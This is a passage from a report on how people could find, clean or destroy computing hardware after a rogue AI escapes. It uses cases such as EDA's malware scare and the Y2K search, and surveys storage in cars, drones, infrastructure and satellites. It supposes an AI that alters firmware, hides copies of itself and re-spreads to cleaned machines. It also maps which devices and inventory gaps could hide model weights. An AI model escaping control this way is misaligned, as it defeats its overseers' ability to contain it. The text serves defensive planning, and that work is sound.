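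The US Economic Development Administration (EDA), a small agency in the Department of Commerce, went much further with much less evidence. In December 2011 the Department of Homeland Security warned of a possible malware infection on the Commerce Department's network. EDA staff believed that 146 of their components were infected because somebody had misread an email listing components on the network as a list of infected ones. The correct figure was two, according to WeLiveSecurity's *U.S. government destroys $170,000 of PCs in malware scare* (2013). The agency disconnected its systems in January 2012, which cut off its email and website, and borrowed surplus laptops from the Census Bureau.

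EDA's chief information officer then decided that the risk of extremely persistent malware, possibly from a foreign government, justified destroying all of the agency's computer equipment. Staff destroyed more than $170,000 worth, including desktops, printers, televisions, cameras, mice and keyboards. They stopped by August 2012 only because the money had run out, leaving equipment worth over $3 million intact, according to the audit report quoted in Securosis' *How Not to Handle a Malware Outbreak*. Fox News' *Too much?* reports that the whole response cost $2.7 million, more than half of the agency's annual technology budget, and that six components were ultimately found to be infected, all easy to repair.

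The Commerce Department's inspector general found no evidence of a widespread infection. The office's 2013 report, *Malware Infections on EDA's Systems Were Overstated*, concluded that EDA should have focused on restoring its systems. When the department took over that work, it used its existing services to restore nearly everything in just over five weeks.

EDA's reasoning for destroying keyboards resembles the worst-case argument for destroying hardware after an AI escape. Its managers thought that the malware might be anywhere and that they couldn't prove otherwise. That left them no obvious reason to spare any device, and only their budget stopped them. A superintelligence would be far more dangerous than the malware EDA feared, so more caution would be reasonable, but the greater danger wouldn't make a mistaken list of infected devices more accurate. Destroying hospital equipment because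 of a similar mistake would also do far more harm than destroying a printer.

In the third case, everyone knew what the computers contained. The Guardian, a British newspaper, held secret documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. On 20 July 2013, under threat of legal action from the British government, editors used angle grinders and drills to destroy the computers in the newspaper's basement while two technicians from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, watched. The campaign group Privacy International later examined the remains and found damage to the chips controlling the keyboard and trackpad as well as to the parts that stored the files, so GCHQ evidently took small, overlooked chips seriously.

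The destruction did not eliminate the documents, because other copies existed abroad. The Guardian had told the government about those copies beforehand, and it continued reporting on the documents from the United States.

### Choosing between cleaning and destruction

These cases suggest that when people have good reason to suspect a device, they should clean it if they can trust its reset path independently, and otherwise destroy it. The reset path is everything involved in returning the device to a known state, such as the program that erases the drive, the firmware that carries out the command and the source of the new software. Trusting it independently means not relying on any component that the AI could have altered. A technician might, for example, replace the drive and rewrite the firmware chip using separate equipment.

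The rule explains Barracuda's advice reasonably well, since the company evidently didn't trust an appliance to be clean after a wipe. It would have saved most of EDA's equipment, because standard repairs could remove the ordinary infections found there. It could also help governments draw up the list of unrecoverable devices that Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want them to prepare in advance. Manufacturers already have some of the necessary information. NIST's draft mentions the statement of volatility, in which a vendor describes the parts of a product that can store data, although vendors don't all describe them in the same way.

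Whether a laptop passes the rule depends on who cleans it. If its owner uses the built-in reset function, the laptop erases itself with software that the AI may have changed. A repair workshop could remove and destroy the drive, install a new one and rewrite the motherboard's firmware from outside. The owner would keep the screen, processor and case. The rule therefore works better for components than for whole devices, since one untrustworthy part does not always mean destroying the rest. In some laptops the storage is soldered to the motherboard, so the workshop may have to destroy both. Smaller chips, such as those in the camera or trackpad, would remain a weak point unless the workshop could reset them too.

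A server is harder to clean because it can have a dozen or more drives, several network and graphics cards and a management controller, each with its own firmware. The Supermicro flaws show why technicians shouldn't rely on the controller's own check. But data centres have trained staff, spare parts and records of what they bought. They also have a strong reason to save a server for running large AI models, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The sensible course would be to destroy the drives, rewrite the other firmware with external equipment where possible, and replace any component that the technicians can't reset. If the manufacturer can't provide a trustworthy way to reset the processors, the rule requires the operator to destroy those too, whatever they cost.

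A sealed sensor usually can't be reset independently. One that measures pressure inside a pump, for example, might have no removable storage and accept new firmware only through the firmware it is already running. Nobody could reset it independently without breaking it open, so people should destroy it if they have good reason to think that the AI altered it. Even much larger devices can be difficult to clean. The University of Tennessee's health science centre notes in its disposal guidance that most routers and switches let users clear their data but not purge it.

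But a sensor with 1 MB of storage is too small to hold a model, so it would be a threat only while weights survived elsewhere. Destroying it might also mean stopping the pump. If the people in charge could disconnect the sensor from the network without stopping the pump, they could leave the sensor in place while they dealt with the devices that might hold weights, then replace it at the next scheduled repair.

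## Counting and finding the processors

People can clean or destroy a device only if they know it exists. Nobody has a list of all the world's computing hardware, so people trying to eliminate a rogue AI would have to compile a list from partial records and searches, each of which misses certain kinds of device.

### How many devices there are

The "internet of things" consists of products with a network connection, such as meters, cameras and factory machines. It included 21.1 billion devices at the end of 2025, 45% of them enterprise connections, according to IoT Analytics' *State of Enterprise IoT* (2026). That total excludes phones, tablets and ordinary computers. IoT Analytics expects 39 billion devices in 2030 and more than 50 billion by 2035, according to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025).

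Saunders (2026), in *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue*, gives a much lower total for 2025 of just over 4 billion connections, about a fifth of the other professional estimate for that year. She was forecasting what network operators will earn, so her figure probably excludes devices that connect through a home or office network.

Chip shipments are higher than either figure. Arm, a British company whose designs are in most phones and many embedded processors, reported that its customers shipped more than 30 billion chips in the year to March 2023. McCormick's *The Hidden Threat of Embedded Systems* reports that manufacturers shipped over 7 billion microprocessors and microcontrollers of every design in 1996.

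Annual chip shipments differ from the number of devices in use because devices accumulate over many years until people throw them away, and one device contains several chips. If manufacturers shipped 30 billion chips a year and each lasted ten years, about 300 billion would be in working equipment at any time, 14 times the number of connected devices that IoT Analytics counts. The difference would consist of extra chips in those devices and chips in phones, computers, and products with no network connection.

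Devices in storage are also hard to find. An old phone in a drawer is included in past shipment figures, but it isn't connected to any network, and shipment records can't show whether it is in the drawer, in another country or in a landfill. Stored devices would still matter in a search for a rogue AI, since any of them might hold a copy.

However, a large share of the connected devices have too little storage to hold a model. Transforma Insights (2026) expects electronic shelf labels, the small screens that show prices in shops, to be among the most numerous connected devices by 2035, and a 1 GB cut-off would exclude them. The people running the operation would want a count of the devices with more storage than the cut-off, which none of these totals provides.

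AI accelerators, the specialised processors that run large models in data centres, are far less common than embedded chips. The research firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia, the dominant supplier, shipped about 3.8 million data-centre processors in 2023, and sales have grown a lot since then.

### Ways to find a device

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network scan | Devices that answer a message | Devices that are switched off, unconnected or behind a router or firewall |
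| Purchase and customs records | Devices sold or imported through official channels | Smuggled devices, and the present location of second-hand ones |
| Hardware bill of materials | Chips inside a known product | Substituted or undocumented parts |
| Register | Devices that their owners declared | Devices that owners forgot or chose not to declare |
| Physical inspection | Almost anything in the places inspected, including unpowered devices | Places that inspectors can't enter or don't know about |
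| Electrical and radio emissions | Running equipment, especially large sites | Most equipment that is switched off |

A network scan sends a message to every address in a range and records which ones answer. The older type of internet address has about 4.3 billion possible values, and one fast computer can try all the public ones in under an hour. But the devices in a household usually share a single public address, so a scan from outside finds the router but not the laptop behind it. The newer type of address has far too many possible values to try one by one. An organisation can find many more devices by scanning its own network from the inside. Repeated scans will also find a computer that is switched off at night, but not one that is never connected to the network.

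Purchase records can reveal devices that don't respond to network scans, but for a laptop that has been resold, they identify only the first owner. Customs records usually describe a shipment by its category, quantity and value, so they are of little help in finding a particular machine.

A hardware bill of materials lists the components in a product. If investigators learned that an AI had altered one model of disk drive, they could use these lists to find which products contain that model. Registers work best when owners need the registration for something. For example, phone networks record the identity number of each handset that connects, but people can use an external drive for years without telling anyone they own it.

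Running electronics use power and give off heat and weak radio signals. These signs make a large data centre hard to hide but are little help in finding a phone in a city. Security teams who sweep rooms for listening devices use an instrument that sends out a radio signal and detects the echo from semiconductors, even in equipment that is switched off. It works only at close range and can't distinguish a drive holding a copy of an AI from a harmless gadget, so it can only assist physical inspection.

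A more direct approach is to look for the AI instead of the hardware. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest tracing a running AI through its internet address, perhaps with help from tools that recognise AI-written text. They think an AI that had spread to only a few data centres would be easy to locate, but warn that tracing one running on home computers or a network of hijacked machines could be "effectively impossible". A copy that was stored but not running would be even harder to find.

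Of these methods, only physical inspection is likely to find an unpowered drive that someone bought second-hand for cash. It is also the slowest, and inspectors need permission or legal authority to enter.

### The year-2000 search

The closest precedent for a worldwide search for chips is the effort to find those that would fail on 1 January 2000. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Companies could check their own software for this fault, but an embedded processor might run a faulty program that its owner had never seen.

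Estimates of the number of embedded chips varied almost threefold. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* put it at up to 25 billion, the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported 35 to 40 billion, and the research company Gartner estimated 50 billion, according to the NZ Herald. A trade article, *Preparing for the Millennium*, estimated more than 70 billion and said 7% to 8% of the systems might fail.

Engineers could rule out most of the simplest chips, because a microcontroller with no information about the date can't get the date wrong. Excluding chips with too little storage would narrow the search for a rogue AI in the same way. But engineers couldn't always tell from what a product did whether its chips were affected. The Los Angeles Times noted that a general-purpose chip might include a running clock that the product's programmer had never used.

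Companies often began by asking the manufacturer, which often didn't know. Equipment makers bought processors from whichever vendor was cheapest and might not know which ones were in a particular machine, according to IndustryWeek's *Far from the madding code*. Some makers had gone out of business, and others no longer felt responsible for equipment that had been resold several times. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, found that specialist companies that supplied parts to the equipment makers often had the expertise. Hospitals asked vendors for letters guaranteeing that medical equipment would work, but many vendors refused or added legal language to protect themselves, Relias Media's *Software vs. embedded systems* reported.

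Operators could also test their equipment instead of asking about it. The Los Angeles Times reported that when staff at one power plant ran a test during a maintenance shutdown, the fault took hours to appear and then gradually spread to other parts of the operation. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, published in early 1999, the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem expected only a small percentage of embedded chips to be faulty, but said this could still mean replacing millions, most of them hard to reach.

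The faulty share was much smaller than anyone had predicted. In early 1999, projections still put the failure rate at 2% to 3%. Tests in the last three months of the year pointed to 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Based on Gartner's total of 50 billion chips, the number of faulty ones fell from at least a billion to about 500,000. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on the whole problem, including ordinary software. The committee considered the money well spent because the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 had shown a real threat.

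Early estimates of how many devices hold a rogue AI could be just as wrong, in either direction.

The year-2000 search could tolerate omissions. John Koskinen, who led the American effort, told Congress in November 1999 that "not every system will be fixed" (International Information Programs, *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, 1999). Organisations had extra staff on duty over the new year, and some switched to manual operation. When a missed chip caused trouble, they usually noticed and repaired it quickly. The fault also couldn't copy itself onto equipment already fixed. A missed copy of a rogue AI, however, might go unnoticed and spread back to cleaned machines.

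Even after the date had passed, nobody could compile a full list of failures. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Germany and Canada, had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Companies had no incentive to publicise their problems. People who find a rogue AI on their equipment might also have little incentive to report it, especially if they would lose the equipment.

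### Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment

A current American programme shows how hard it is to remove known equipment from known owners. The US government considers equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE a security risk, and in March 2020 a new law directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, to help smaller carriers remove it. The FCC set up the programme that December, and it pays carriers to remove, replace and dispose of the equipment.

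The programme was short of money from the start. The FCC approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion but had only $1.9 billion, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Carriers at first received 39.5% of their approved amounts, according to a later FCC notice (2026). Only five companies had finished by January 2024 (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC*, 2024). In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion.

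By 15 June 2026, carriers with up to two million customers had certified that the work was complete for 53 of 126 applications. The FCC counts applications, not companies. Most of these carriers had a deadline of 8 May, but the FCC gave 26 companies more time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions*. The FCC granted four more extensions in September, one of them until March 2027 (*Streamlined Resolution of Requests*, 2026). Another 14 companies got extensions in October, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *FCC OKs 14 More 'Rip And Replace' Extensions*.

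Much of the delay has come from replacing equipment rather than finding it. One carrier in Alaska had removed everything by the summer of 2026 but was still connecting the last parts of its new network. Another faced a wait of up to 12 months for equipment because data-centre construction had used up the supply. A campaign against a rogue AI could go faster by not replacing the devices it destroyed, but people would lose the services they provided.

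Some equipment did go missing, however. A Texas carrier certified that it had removed and disposed of all the equipment, although it had lost some and never recovered it (FCC, *In the Matter of Texas 10, LLC*, 2026). It agreed to pay $10,000. In October a Utah provider agreed to pay $11,000 after admitting it couldn't confirm that it had properly destroyed its equipment (Cole, *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*, 2026). The FCC also proposed a $14,000 penalty for a third company that had refused to let inspectors into two sites.

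These are a few cases among many carriers, but they are more worrying as a precedent because nothing suggests that anyone was hiding equipment to keep using it. The carriers were also working on their own networks, with public money and years to do the work. The final certification covers only equipment that was in the carrier's network when it applied, so it need not account for a Huawei device that was outside the network on that date.

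### Estimating what a list misses

Investigators can estimate how many devices an inventory misses by comparing two lists made in different ways. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of a later catch has marks.

Suppose a network scan of a large organisation finds 8,000 devices. Its purchase records list 6,000, of which 5,000 also appear in the scan. The scan therefore found five-sixths of the purchased devices. If it found the same share of all the organisation's devices, then 8,000 is five-sixths of the total:

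8,000 × 6,000 ÷ 5,000 = 9,600

The two lists together contain 9,000 different devices, because 8,000 plus 6,000 counts the shared 5,000 twice. About 600 devices are therefore on neither list, and the calculation doesn't show where they are.

The estimate also assumes that a device on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In practice, both lists tend to miss the same devices. A second-hand laptop that an employee brought from home and keeps switched off won't be in the purchase records or the scan. If the organisation had 2,000 such devices in addition to the 9,600, neither list would change, so the estimate would stay the same. The true total would be 11,600, with 2,600 devices on neither list instead of 600.

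Missed matches push the estimate up. If 200 of the shared devices had different names in the two lists and nobody noticed, the overlap would appear to be 4,800 and the estimated total would rise to 10,000. This error is less dangerous, since it would only send people looking for devices that don't exist.

The best lists to compare are those that miss different devices, such as a network scan and a physical search of randomly chosen rooms. A third list can help statisticians detect whether the others are related, but adding more lists won't reveal a kind of device that all of them miss. A rogue AI might also be able to alter the records behind several lists, so at least one list should come from a source it couldn't have changed, such as people walking through the building and writing down what they see.

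### Tracking AI accelerators

AI accelerators are much easier to track than ordinary embedded chips. Only a few companies design them, and a single one can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so sellers and buyers have good reason to keep records. Barnett and colleagues note that production is concentrated in dozens of highly advanced factories. A simple microcontroller can cost less than a dollar, and its manufacturer may not know which product it ended up in.

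*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that governments reliably track high-end AI chips through shipment monitoring, inventories and geolocation. The main aim is to keep the chips away from terrorists and hostile states, but the same records could help people find machines that a rogue AI might run on.

In 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated how ready such measures were. They saw no technological obstacle to inspecting data centres periodically or to tracking shipments, including past ones, through manufacturers and distributors. They judged that moving accelerators into a small number of registered data centres would take significant effort. Location tracking built into the hardware got their lowest rating, which they used for measures with no working prototype. They urged governments to begin international tracking soon because tracking would get harder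 with time.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message that only that chip can answer correctly and timing the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond and no signal can go faster, so if the answer arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 km of the server. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy.

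Hendrycks and colleagues were more optimistic about this than Barnett's group, classing the addition of geolocation through a firmware update as a well-defined technical problem. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country its chips were in, which suggests that a basic check is feasible without new hardware. In May of that year, US senators had proposed making location checks compulsory for exported AI chips.

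An optional check covers only the customers who install it, and a chip that is switched off can't respond. An AI that controlled a server might also interfere with software running there, which is a good reason to build the check into the chip. For an operation starting in late 2026, the records of manufacturers, distributors and data-centre operators would probably be more useful for counting and finding processors than checks on the chips themselves.

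Those records have gaps too, partly because the high price that justifies tracking accelerators also encourages people to smuggle them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a wide range that shows how little outsiders know about this trade. Retired chips leave another gap. Hendrycks and colleagues list verifying that owners have decommissioned obsolete chips among the harder problems, those that better technology alone won't solve.

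Even a complete register of accelerators would lead investigators only to data centres, not to a copy of the AI on a laptop or external drive elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues also gave their lowest readiness rating to monitoring or restricting consumer hardware.

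## Chips in vehicles, drones and infrastructure

Outside data centres, most processors are in products that people buy for purposes other than computing, such as driving, flying or heating a building. The owners rarely know how many chips these products contain, and the companies that assembled them may not know either. Removing one chip can stop the whole product from working, so people removing a rogue AI would also have to decide whether they could do without the product.

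### The processors in an electric car

A car's control units are small computers that each handle one job. When it rains, for example, a windscreen sensor sends a reading to a microcontroller, which switches on the wiper motor. Other units manage the brakes, airbags, door locks and battery. A typical car has about 25 to 35 microcontrollers and a luxury car 60 to 70, according to embedded world's *Chip crisis highlights importance of embedded systems for modern cars* (2026). The trade website Microcontroller Tips gives a higher figure of 60 to 100 control units in an average vehicle, each with its own microcontroller. Inspectors would have to find out the number for each model.

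These microcontrollers usually have between a few dozen kilobytes and 16 MB of storage, far too little for a capable model. But a modern car also has a few much more powerful computers. One runs the touchscreen and resembles a tablet. Another, the driver-assistance computer, interprets images from the car's cameras and can steer or brake. Nvidia's Thor, a recent example, should manage about 1,000 trillion calculations a second, according to embedded world. The version that Nvidia sells to developers has 64 GB of memory.

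That is enough to run the 27-billion-parameter model that PrismML shrank for the iPhone, even in the ordinary 18 GB version. Here too, the time needed to read the weights limits the speed. At 273 GB a second, Thor would need about 66 milliseconds to read them for each token, so the car could produce about 15 tokens a second if its computer were doing nothing else.

The table lists the processors in an imaginary but realistic electric car from the expensive end of the market.

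| Part of the car | Processors | Typical storage | Most it could do for a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-assistance computer | 1 | 256 GB | run a model |
| Touchscreen computer | 1 | 128 GB | run a small model |
| Mobile-network unit | 1 | 4 GB | store a small model |
| Gateway between the car's internal networks | 1 | 16 MB | hold a restart program |
| Cameras and radar | 12 | up to 16 MB | hold a restart program |
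| Battery, motor and charging | 12 | up to 16 MB | hold a restart program |
| Brakes, steering and airbags | 8 | up to 16 MB | hold a restart program |
| Doors, seats, lights and heating | 26 | up to 2 MB | hold a restart program |
| Tyre sensors and keys | 6 | under 100 KB | hold a very short program |

Two of the car's 68 processors could run a model, and one more could store one. With a cut-off of 1 GB, inspectors would need to deal with only those three, plus any removable storage. A memory card in a dashboard camera could also hold a model, and the carmaker would have no record of the card. To rule out restart programs as well, inspectors would have to check the other 65 processors, which would take nearly 22 hours per car at 20 minutes each.

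A mechanic can usually unbolt a car's larger computers from behind the dashboard or under a seat. Their storage chips are part of the circuit board, so the workshop would normally replace the whole board. The small control units are harder to reach because they are spread through the doors, seats, brakes and high-voltage battery. Carmakers can update many of them over the internet, which is far quicker, but the update passes through the mobile-network unit and the gateway. If the AI had altered either one, nobody could trust the result.

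A car without its touchscreen computer may lose its navigation, heating controls and speed display. Losing the driver-assistance computer disables functions such as automatic emergency braking, and a driverless taxi can't move without it. Carmakers are replacing groups of control units with central computers, and Thor can handle both the touchscreen and automated driving. Future cars will therefore have fewer processors to check, but more of their functions will depend on the processor most capable of running an AI.

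### What carmakers know about their parts

Carmakers keep a build record for each car, and most governments register the owner's name and address, so cars are much easier to find than laptops. The records are less reliable about the chips inside, a problem American officials ran into when they drafted a rule to keep Chinese and Russian technology out of internet-connected cars.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule in January 2025 as *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). The bureau had found that one car can have hundreds of suppliers. Carmakers typically know their immediate suppliers well, often through contracts lasting years, but they know much less about those suppliers' own suppliers. Customs records are little help because they focus on the country a part came from, not on who owns the company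 that made it.

The bureau originally wanted companies to submit a hardware bill of materials for the equipment that connects a car to the outside world. Companies objected to the workload, and suppliers said the lists would reveal trade secrets to their customers. Under the final rule, companies keep their own records and certify each year that they have investigated their supply chains. They may rely on statements from their suppliers.

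The records would be incomplete even if every company complied. For automated driving, the rule covers the software but not the hardware, so the hardware checks generally don't cover the computer most able to run a model. The ban on connection hardware starts only with model year 2030, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and many older cars will still be on the road then. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, supported the gradual start because changing such a complex supply chain "can't happen overnight".

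Officials also considered letting companies just keep records and recall any car with a prohibited part. They rejected this partly because carmakers have always struggled to complete recalls, since some owners never get the notice and others have sold the car. A recall is the closest existing procedure for removing a particular chip from every car of one model, so an operation against a rogue AI would probably face the same problem. Owners would probably be even less willing to cooperate if the operation took computers away without replacing them.

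### Drones and robots

A small drone has a flight controller and a motor controller for each propeller. The flight controller reads the motion sensors and calculates how fast each propeller should turn. Flight controllers commonly use a microcontroller with 0.5 to 2 MB of storage, and motor controllers have a few dozen kilobytes. Neither could hold a capable model, but the memory card in the drone's camera could. Some drones also carry a separate AI computer.

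Ukraine's military intelligence agency found an AI computer in the V2U, a Russian drone that uses image recognition to pick out targets (DroneXL, 2025). The computer was a Chinese-made board with a processor from Nvidia's Jetson Orin family, which is sold with 4 to 64 GB of memory. Investigators also found a Raspberry Pi 4 in a Russian jet-powered drone, according to heise online's *Russian jet kamikaze drone with Raspberry Pi 4*. With enough memory, either computer could run an AI model small enough for a phone. If a technician removed the AI computer, a pilot could often still fly the drone by hand, but the drone couldn't fly at all without its flight controller.

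A humanoid robot has a similar layout on a larger scale, with motor controllers for its many joints and one or two central computers. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), warns that millions of robots could be one software update away from serving a hostile AI. Its main concern is robots that can move freely, handle objects skilfully and run artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can) on their own hardware. It recommends giving each robot only the processing power its job requires, since a robot that can't run a large model is probably less useful to an attacker.

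A robot's computing power also affects how people could remove the AI. An AI running elsewhere could control a robot with a weak processor over a network, but cutting the connection would end that control. A robot with a powerful computer might hold a copy of the AI and keep acting after people had disconnected it, so somebody would have to find the robot.

Some of the safety measures that Vermeer and colleagues suggest would also help with a search. For example, robots could broadcast their location and status, and accept new software only through a cable at an authorised charging station. But Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that malicious builders could ignore such rules, and that the number of robots they expect might make inspections hard. Restrictions would also have an economic cost, because the most capable robots are likely to be the most useful.

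Drones are harder to trace than cars. Many countries require owners to register the larger ones, but a hobbyist can build a drone from parts bought from several sellers, none of whom would have a record of the finished machine. Armed forces know what drones they have, but they keep the details secret and would be reluctant to give any up during a war. Lost drones end up in forests and lakes and on rooftops. Their batteries run down, but a memory card can keep its contents for years. A crash may break a drone into pieces but leave the storage chip intact.

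Recent American restrictions on foreign equipment do little about machines already in use. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of products the government considers a security risk, and new models on the list generally can't get the approval they need for sale. The list has included foreign-made drones and their critical components since December 2025, according to Mondaq. In July 2026 the FCC added foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids and four-legged machines. People may keep using robot models the FCC had already approved, according to DLA Piper's *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026).

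### Tracing the parts of recovered drones

The war in Ukraine has produced the most detailed public evidence of what investigators can learn by taking such machines apart. By early August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence had identified 5,816 foreign-made components in 202 Russian weapon systems, according to TechRadar (2026). UNITED24 Media reported that the agency's list for one upgraded attack drone has 97 foreign components, 65 of them from American manufacturers. Most components in such lists aren't processors, and many are simpler parts such as transistors and voltage regulators.

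Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that tracks weapons, has documented more than 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons in Ukraine (Hayes, *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, 2025). Investigators photograph each part, record its markings and ask the manufacturer who bought it. They sent more than 1,500 such requests between February 2022 and April 2025.

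The marking on one part in an Iranian-designed Shahed drone showed that a Chinese factory made it between 9 and 15 January 2023. Investigators recovered the drone on 22 April, so a list of where chips are could be out of date in about three months. Investigators also traced two components from North Korean missiles to a European company, which had legally exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong. Records named three Chinese wholesalers as the customers but didn't show how the parts got from China to North Korea.

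Investigators often can't identify a component from its markings. In a sample of nearly 2,000 components from 20 Shahed-type drones, they could identify the brand of just over 1,400, or roughly 70%. Some parts are counterfeits, and many others are made without serial numbers. Investigators also see only some of the wreckage. Daly (2026) reports in *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones* that many of the markings in two Russian drones had been deliberately damaged, so analysts had to reconstruct them. DW noted that the model and batch numbers on some transistors are visible only under a microscope. The V2U had Russian labels although most of its parts were Chinese.

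These investigations trace a chip back to its manufacturer. People searching for a rogue AI would often have to trace chips forward, from the manufacturer's sales records to their current locations, and those records tend to end at a distributor or wholesaler. However, the team found that hundreds of supply chains led back to a handful of large distributors, so those distributors' records would be a sensible place to start. A marking identifies only the chip, so inspectors would still have to read its memory to learn whether it held part of an AI.

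### Utilities, buildings and hospitals

Infrastructure contains many small processors that control physical equipment, but they are often connected to ordinary computers with far more storage. In a water-treatment plant, an industrial controller with a few megabytes of storage might open and close the valves, while engineers write its programs on a desktop PC in the next room. The PC is more likely to hold a model. Inspectors who asked the plant only for a list of its industrial controllers would miss the PC.

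| Equipment | Could it hold a model? | Who has records | What happens if someone removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial controller | Usually not | Plant owner, maintenance company | The process it controls may stop |
| Smart meter | No | Electricity company | The company loses readings; the customer may lose power briefly |
| Home router | Usually not | Internet provider, if it supplied the router | The household loses its internet connection |
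| Heating, lift or door controller | Usually not | Building manager, installer | Heating, lifts or electronic locks may stop |
| Security-camera recorder | Yes | Building manager, installer | Recording stops |
| Computer in a hospital scanner | Yes, and some could run one | Hospital, manufacturer | The hospital can't use the scanner |
| Pacemaker | No | Hospital, manufacturer | The patient needs surgery |

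In building systems, the type of product is a poor guide to whether a device could store or run a model. The chip that opens a door has almost no storage, but a recorder for security cameras may have several terabytes, enough for Kimi K3.1 Pro at four bits per weight. Many hospital scanners use a powerful graphics processor to turn measurements into images, and that processor could also run a model. A hospital could first disconnect the scanner from its network, then replace the drive when another scanner was available.

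Smart meters have some of the best records, because the electricity company knows the address of each one. But if a technician could replace ten a day, replacing a million would take 1,000 technicians 100 working days. A meter has too little storage for a model, so replacing meters would be worthwhile only if there were good evidence that the AI had altered their firmware. The case for leaving pacemakers alone is even stronger, because the surgery to remove them would put patients at risk and their chips couldn't hold the AI either.

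### Undocumented radios in solar inverters

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that homes and power grids use. Many inverters have a radio or network connection so that the manufacturer can monitor and update them. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart some Chinese-made inverters and found communication devices that the product documents didn't mention. One of its two unnamed sources said experts had also found undocumented devices, including mobile radios, in some Chinese batteries. The sources feared that someone could use the devices to get around firewalls and disrupt the power supply, but they didn't name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found.

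The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to what it called "distorting and smearing" China's infrastructure achievements. The US Department of Energy said that undocumented functions might not be malicious, but that buyers needed to know about them. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025) that the article was "short on fact and long on innuendo".

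The department later had its national laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. Its report, dated 20 January 2026, found no definitive evidence that anyone had deliberately added malicious wireless functions, according to Groom, writing for Reuters. Two inverters differed from their documents, but the department judged the differences unintentional. Such differences can arise because a product's documents often list only the communication features that are switched on, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). A Danish trade group also ruled out a link between the American reports and suspicious components found in non-solar energy equipment in Denmark.

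The inspection weakens the suggestion of sabotage but doesn't settle the claim about batteries. It also shows that a parts list can leave out a working radio without anyone intending to deceive. Even if the 30 inverters were a random sample, two mismatches would be consistent with a true mismatch rate from about 1% to 22%. A radio chip is too small to hold a capable model, but it could connect equipment that its owner believed was offline. People isolating a site during an AI emergency would therefore need to check for radio signals as well as read the documents.

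An inverter can keep working without its radio. Manufacturers can sell inverters without wireless parts and let installers add an approved communication device later, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Concerns over lack of clarity, transparency as US bans foreign power inverters*. A technician could unplug a radio that is a separate module, and the owner would lose remote monitoring but keep the electricity. If the radio is built into the main circuit board, the owner may need a new inverter.

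The FCC put foreign-made connected inverters on its Covered List in July 2026, then substantially narrowed the definition in August, according to Steptoe. As with robots, the July decision left previously approved models in use. TechCentral reported that the European Solar Manufacturing Council, an industry group, estimates that Chinese-made inverters already serve more than 200 gigawatts of Europe's solar capacity, which totaled 338 gigawatts at the end of 2024.

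### Satellites and the seabed

The main difficulty with satellites is reaching them. Operators and governments track almost every working satellite, but no existing service could send someone to replace a chip in most of them. Many older satellites have slow, radiation-resistant processors and little storage. Newer ones increasingly use commercial chips, and companies have begun to put AI accelerators in orbit. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, which then ran a version of Google's Gemma.

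Companies are planning much larger projects. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites carrying its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. If companies build even a small part of this, technicians will be unable to reach some of the hardware best able to run a large model.

An operator can destroy a satellite in low orbit by commanding it to re-enter the atmosphere, where most or all of it burns up. If a rogue AI controlled the satellite's computer and ignored the command, the operator might have to wait years for the orbit to decay. Satellites in much higher orbits take too long to fall back to Earth. Operators usually move old ones out of the way and switch them off, which leaves their data storage in space. Destroying working satellites would also deprive people of navigation,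 weather forecasts and communications.

Most electronics on the seabed are in repeaters, which strengthen the signal in internet cables and are typically 60 to 100 km apart. Repeaters have very little programmable hardware and no room for an AI model. Cable owners know where the repeaters are, but a ship has to lift the cable to reach one, which can take days or weeks and interrupts traffic.

Some companies have put servers underwater. Microsoft sank a container with 864 of them off Orkney in Scotland in 2018 and raised it two years later, and a Chinese company runs a commercial underwater data centre off Hainan. These servers could store and run large models, but they get their electricity and network connection through cables from the shore. Staff on land could cut both, then wait for a ship to bring up the drives.

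## Destroying or disabling hardware over a wide area

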